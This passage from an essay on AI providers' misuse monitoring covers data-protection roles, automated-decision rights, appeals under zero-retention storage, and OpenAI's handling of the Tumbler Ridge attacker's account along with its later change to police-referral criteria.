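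The rules also depend on whether the company is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles it on a customer's instructions. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) includes abuse monitoring in OpenAI's work as a processor. That role fits a search for misuse within one customer's accounts. If a provider searches across many customers for an attack campaign and none of them requested the search, it looks more like the provider's own purpose. The provider may then need to act as a controller and give its own justification for the search.

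**Automated decisions.** People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can generally still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Losing a chatbot account might be significant enough if the person's livelihood depends on it, but probably isn't if they use it for recipes.

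Two court decisions suggest how this could apply to flagged accounts. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over driver accounts it had deactivated, finding that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A similar problem could arise if an employer dismissed someone because of an AI provider's alert, even if a person signed the dismissal letter.

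### Review and appeal when the customer has the text

A human reviewer can correct a classifier's mistake only if they have enough information to recognize it. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, an approved employee can read a flagged conversation and may find that a supposed attack was an authorized security test. Under Private Safety Processing, an OpenAI employee who sees only "cyber, high severity" can't check this. The customer can investigate and choose to send OpenAI the relevant text as part of an appeal.

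This protects a company's secrets, but the person flagged may not control the appeal. An employee or a user of the company's app may have no contract with the AI provider. The employer could refuse to share the conversation because it contains confidential information, or might prefer to blame the employee. In a fair process, the person would learn what the alert was about, where possible, and have a chance to explain before the employer takes serious action.

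Customers also take on more of the work. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they investigate the alerts from Anthropic's system themselves. A large bank already has security staff who can do this and who know which employees are allowed to test its defenses, but a small company may have nobody to do it. Gogia thinks zero data retention moves the work of investigating alerts to the customer without removing it.

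The worst case for safety is a customer who is responsible for the misuse. Sending that customer an alert reveals to the attacker what the monitor detected. The provider can still suspend the account, but it may have to decide based on a category and severity, without the conversation that could confirm them. Checking customers before granting them zero retention reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a legitimate company can have a malicious employee or resell access to people it hasn't checked.

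Keeping transcripts can itself harm people. A thief or a dishonest employee could expose them, and a court could order the provider to hand them over. People may also avoid asking about an illness or a legal problem if they think a stranger could read the question. Letting customers control storage reduces the provider's access, but when the customer is an employer, its workers may worry more about their employer reading their conversations than about an AI company doing so.

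### When a provider contacts the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its abuse detection systems and investigators flagged the account for furthering violent activities. The company considered contacting the police but decided that the account didn't show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack.

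OpenAI had found the account and staff had considered what to do, so the dispute was about the threshold for referring it to the police. OpenAI's critics argued that if an account was dangerous enough to ban, the police should have had a chance to compare it with what they already knew. Police had previously visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns. The ban alone also did little to keep the attacker away from ChatGPT. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

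OpenAI then changed its referral criteria. It said a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. It also said it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

The argument for caution is that violent fiction, angry remarks and real plans can look alike, while real attackers are extremely rare. Suppose 10 of a provider's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a review process refers eight of them to the police, along with 1 in 100,000 of the other users. The police would receive 1,008 referrals, of which eight would be correct. A wrong referral could bring armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, and fear of this could stop people from asking for help.

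Referring some users to the police may still be justified despite these numbers, because eight correct referrals could save many lives, and police can start with records they already have instead of sending officers to someone's home. But a classifier score alone would be a poor reason for a referral. The provider should have a trained person read the surrounding conversation, and send the police only what they need to assess the threat. Canada's private-sector privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but doesn't require it.

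The new storage systems wouldn't have changed what OpenAI could read in this case, because they are for business and API customers, and OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover personal ChatGPT plans. If a similar flag came from a business using Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have only the alert's category and severity. The police would have to get the conversation from the customer, whose copy might be gone after 30 days.
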